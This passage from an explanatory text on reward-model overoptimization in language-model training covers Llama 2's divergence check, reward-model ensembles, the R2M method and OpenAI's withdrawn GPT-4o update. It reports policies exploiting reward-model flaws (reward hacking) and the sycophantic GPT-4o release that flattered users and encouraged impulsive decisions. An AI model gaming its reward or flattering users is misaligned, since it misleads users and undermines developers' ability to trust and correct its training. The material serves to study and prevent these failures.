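A second reward model can reveal exploitation, though it doesn't prevent it. Meta's check of Llama 2, described earlier, found no divergence between its own reward models and a more general one. If the policy had been exploiting flaws peculiar to Meta's reward models, their scores should have kept rising while the general model's scores stalled or fell. Touvron and colleagues suggested that their regular updates were helping to prevent such exploitation.

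The check has a weakness. Meta also mixed public preference datasets into the training data of its main reward models, so the two sets of reward models could share errors, and a policy that exploited a shared error would score well on both. Meta kept the public data partly because it thought more varied comparisons might make the reward model harder to exploit.

Anthropic's similar check did find a divergence, after about 150,000 answers. Llama 2's longest runs went past that number, and InstructGPT's went well past it. Neither was necessarily overoptimized, because Anthropic's policies trained with almost no penalty and, in that test, against a reward model that the team didn't update. A developer therefore can't decide when to stop from the number of training samples alone.

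### Training against several reward models

A developer can also make the reward itself harder to exploit by combining several reward models. Coste and colleagues trained five copies of the same reward model on the same data. The copies differed only in the random starting values of the new output layer and in the order of the training examples. The team tried three ways of combining their scores:

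- **Mean:** the average of the five scores.
- **Worst case:** the lowest of the five scores.
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** the average minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts.

Suppose one of the five models is flawed, and they score a bad answer 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0. All five score a good answer 1.2. The bad answer wins under the mean, with 1.44 against 1.2, but loses under the worst-case rule, with 0.9 against 1.2. It also loses under uncertainty weighting with λ = 0.5, because the variance of 0.62 lowers its score to 1.13.

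In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles using the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimization. They raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average result from single 44M reward models. In PPO, the ensembles reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a β of 0.01 eliminated it with no noticeable loss of quality, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong.

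The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter gold model scored the PPO policy trained with an ensemble higher than one trained with a single reward model of the same size. The reward models were trained on noisy labels.

| Size of each reward model | Reward-to-policy ratio | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7M | 0.005 | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| 44M | 0.03 | 60.2% | 62.2% | 63.0% |
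| 1.3B | 0.93 | 56.2% | 62.9% | 63.1% |

Ensembles still helped when each reward model was almost as large as the policy, so they add to the benefit of size. They can also take little extra compute when the reward model is small. By the earlier estimate that compute per answer is proportional to 5 + r, where r is the reward-to-policy size ratio, using five reward models instead of one would add only about 3% at InstructGPT's lowest ratio, but 67% if each were the size of the policy.

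The experiments also show that reward models of equal size can differ in robustness. Among the five 44M models trained on clean labels, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize in best-of-n selection, while some with lower losses did. A developer choosing a single reward model by its validation loss could have picked one that was easier to exploit.

Ensembles are limited because five reward models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. Sample answers from Coste and colleagues suggest this. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained against a single reward model named the right airport and then repeated itself at length. The uncertainty-weighted policy repeated itself much less, but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is just to the south. Disagreement among the reward models had not trained the policy to avoid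 such errors. The models in these experiments are also far smaller than current chat models, and the team didn't test ensembles alongside fresh human comparisons.

Meta used one reward model to score helpfulness and another to score safety. PPO used the safety score if the prompt was flagged as risky or that score fell below 0.15, and otherwise used the helpfulness score. The policy could therefore gain little from a helpful but dangerous answer if the safety model gave it a low score. On Meta's safety test, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers fell below it.

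For Gemma 3, Google averaged the weights of several reward models into one. The merged model gives a single score, so the developer can't penalize disagreement among the original models.

### Updating the reward model during reinforcement learning

Weekly updates leave the reward model frozen while each policy trains. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M, which updates part of the reward model at every training step without new human labels. For chat, they used the 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model from the Skywork series described earlier to train policies of 3 and 8 billion parameters, so the reward model was about 2.7 times the size of the smaller policy and about the same size as the larger one.

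R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes as it processes an answer. A small added component combines these with the reward model's own representation of the answer. After each policy update, R2M trains only this component and the reward model's output layer, using the highest- and lowest-scored answers to each prompt as the preferred and rejected answers. An extra loss term widens the gaps between scores, because a policy's answers to a prompt become more alike as training continues.

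The team compared this with training against a frozen reward model and with two partial versions of the method. All the training runs in the table used a variant of REINFORCE. The figures are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length.

| Reward model during training | 3B policy | 8B policy |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 15.5% | 22.9% |
| Frozen | 21.9% | 28.4% |
| Only the output layer updated | 23.2% | 31.0% |
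| Hidden states added, nothing updated | 15.8% | 24.4% |
| R2M | 24.8% | 34.5% |

Policies trained with R2M also wrote answers about 8% shorter than those trained against the frozen model, so longer answers can't explain the gain. On a separate summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, R2M raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%. Updating only the output layer lowered it to 66.9%, below the 75.3% baseline, so a poorly designed update can perform worse than leaving the reward model frozen.

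Training with R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out human preference data, from 72.3% to 77.4% with the 3B policy and to 78.6% with the 8B one. The training and test data came from the same dataset, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds of conversation.

R2M's main weakness as a defense against exploitation is that its training pairs come from the reward model's own scores. If the reward model ranks a padded answer highest and a good one lowest, the update treats that ranking as correct and strengthens the error. Using only the highest- and lowest-scored answers probably makes the labels more reliable on average, but a policy exploiting a flaw produces answers that the reward model wrongly ranks at the top. R2M's policies moved further from their starting point and still won more often, which is encouraging. However, the team measured the finished policies' quality and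 didn't plot a trusted measure against KL divergence throughout training, so the results don't show where quality would peak.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented failure in a widely used product involved the reward signals. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what it thought had gone wrong in a post the following month, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

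OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the model's behavior. One update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to answers. It also brought in fresher data and changed how the model used memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI added that user ratings can favor agreeable answers, which probably made the problem worse.

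Reweighting reward signals can change which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a candid one, and the user-rating signal scores it 2 points above. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.7 lower. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.2 higher, so reinforcement learning starts to favor flattery even though neither signal has changed.

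OpenAI released the new version even though some expert testers had said its behavior felt slightly off. Automated evaluations looked good, users in a small live trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy. The live trial had the same weakness as scoring held-out prompts with the training reward model, because users who give flattery a thumbs-up are also likely to prefer a flattering model.

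OpenAI's account doesn't mention the size of any reward model. As with InstructGPT's hedging, a larger reward model trained on the same ratings would probably have learned the same preference.
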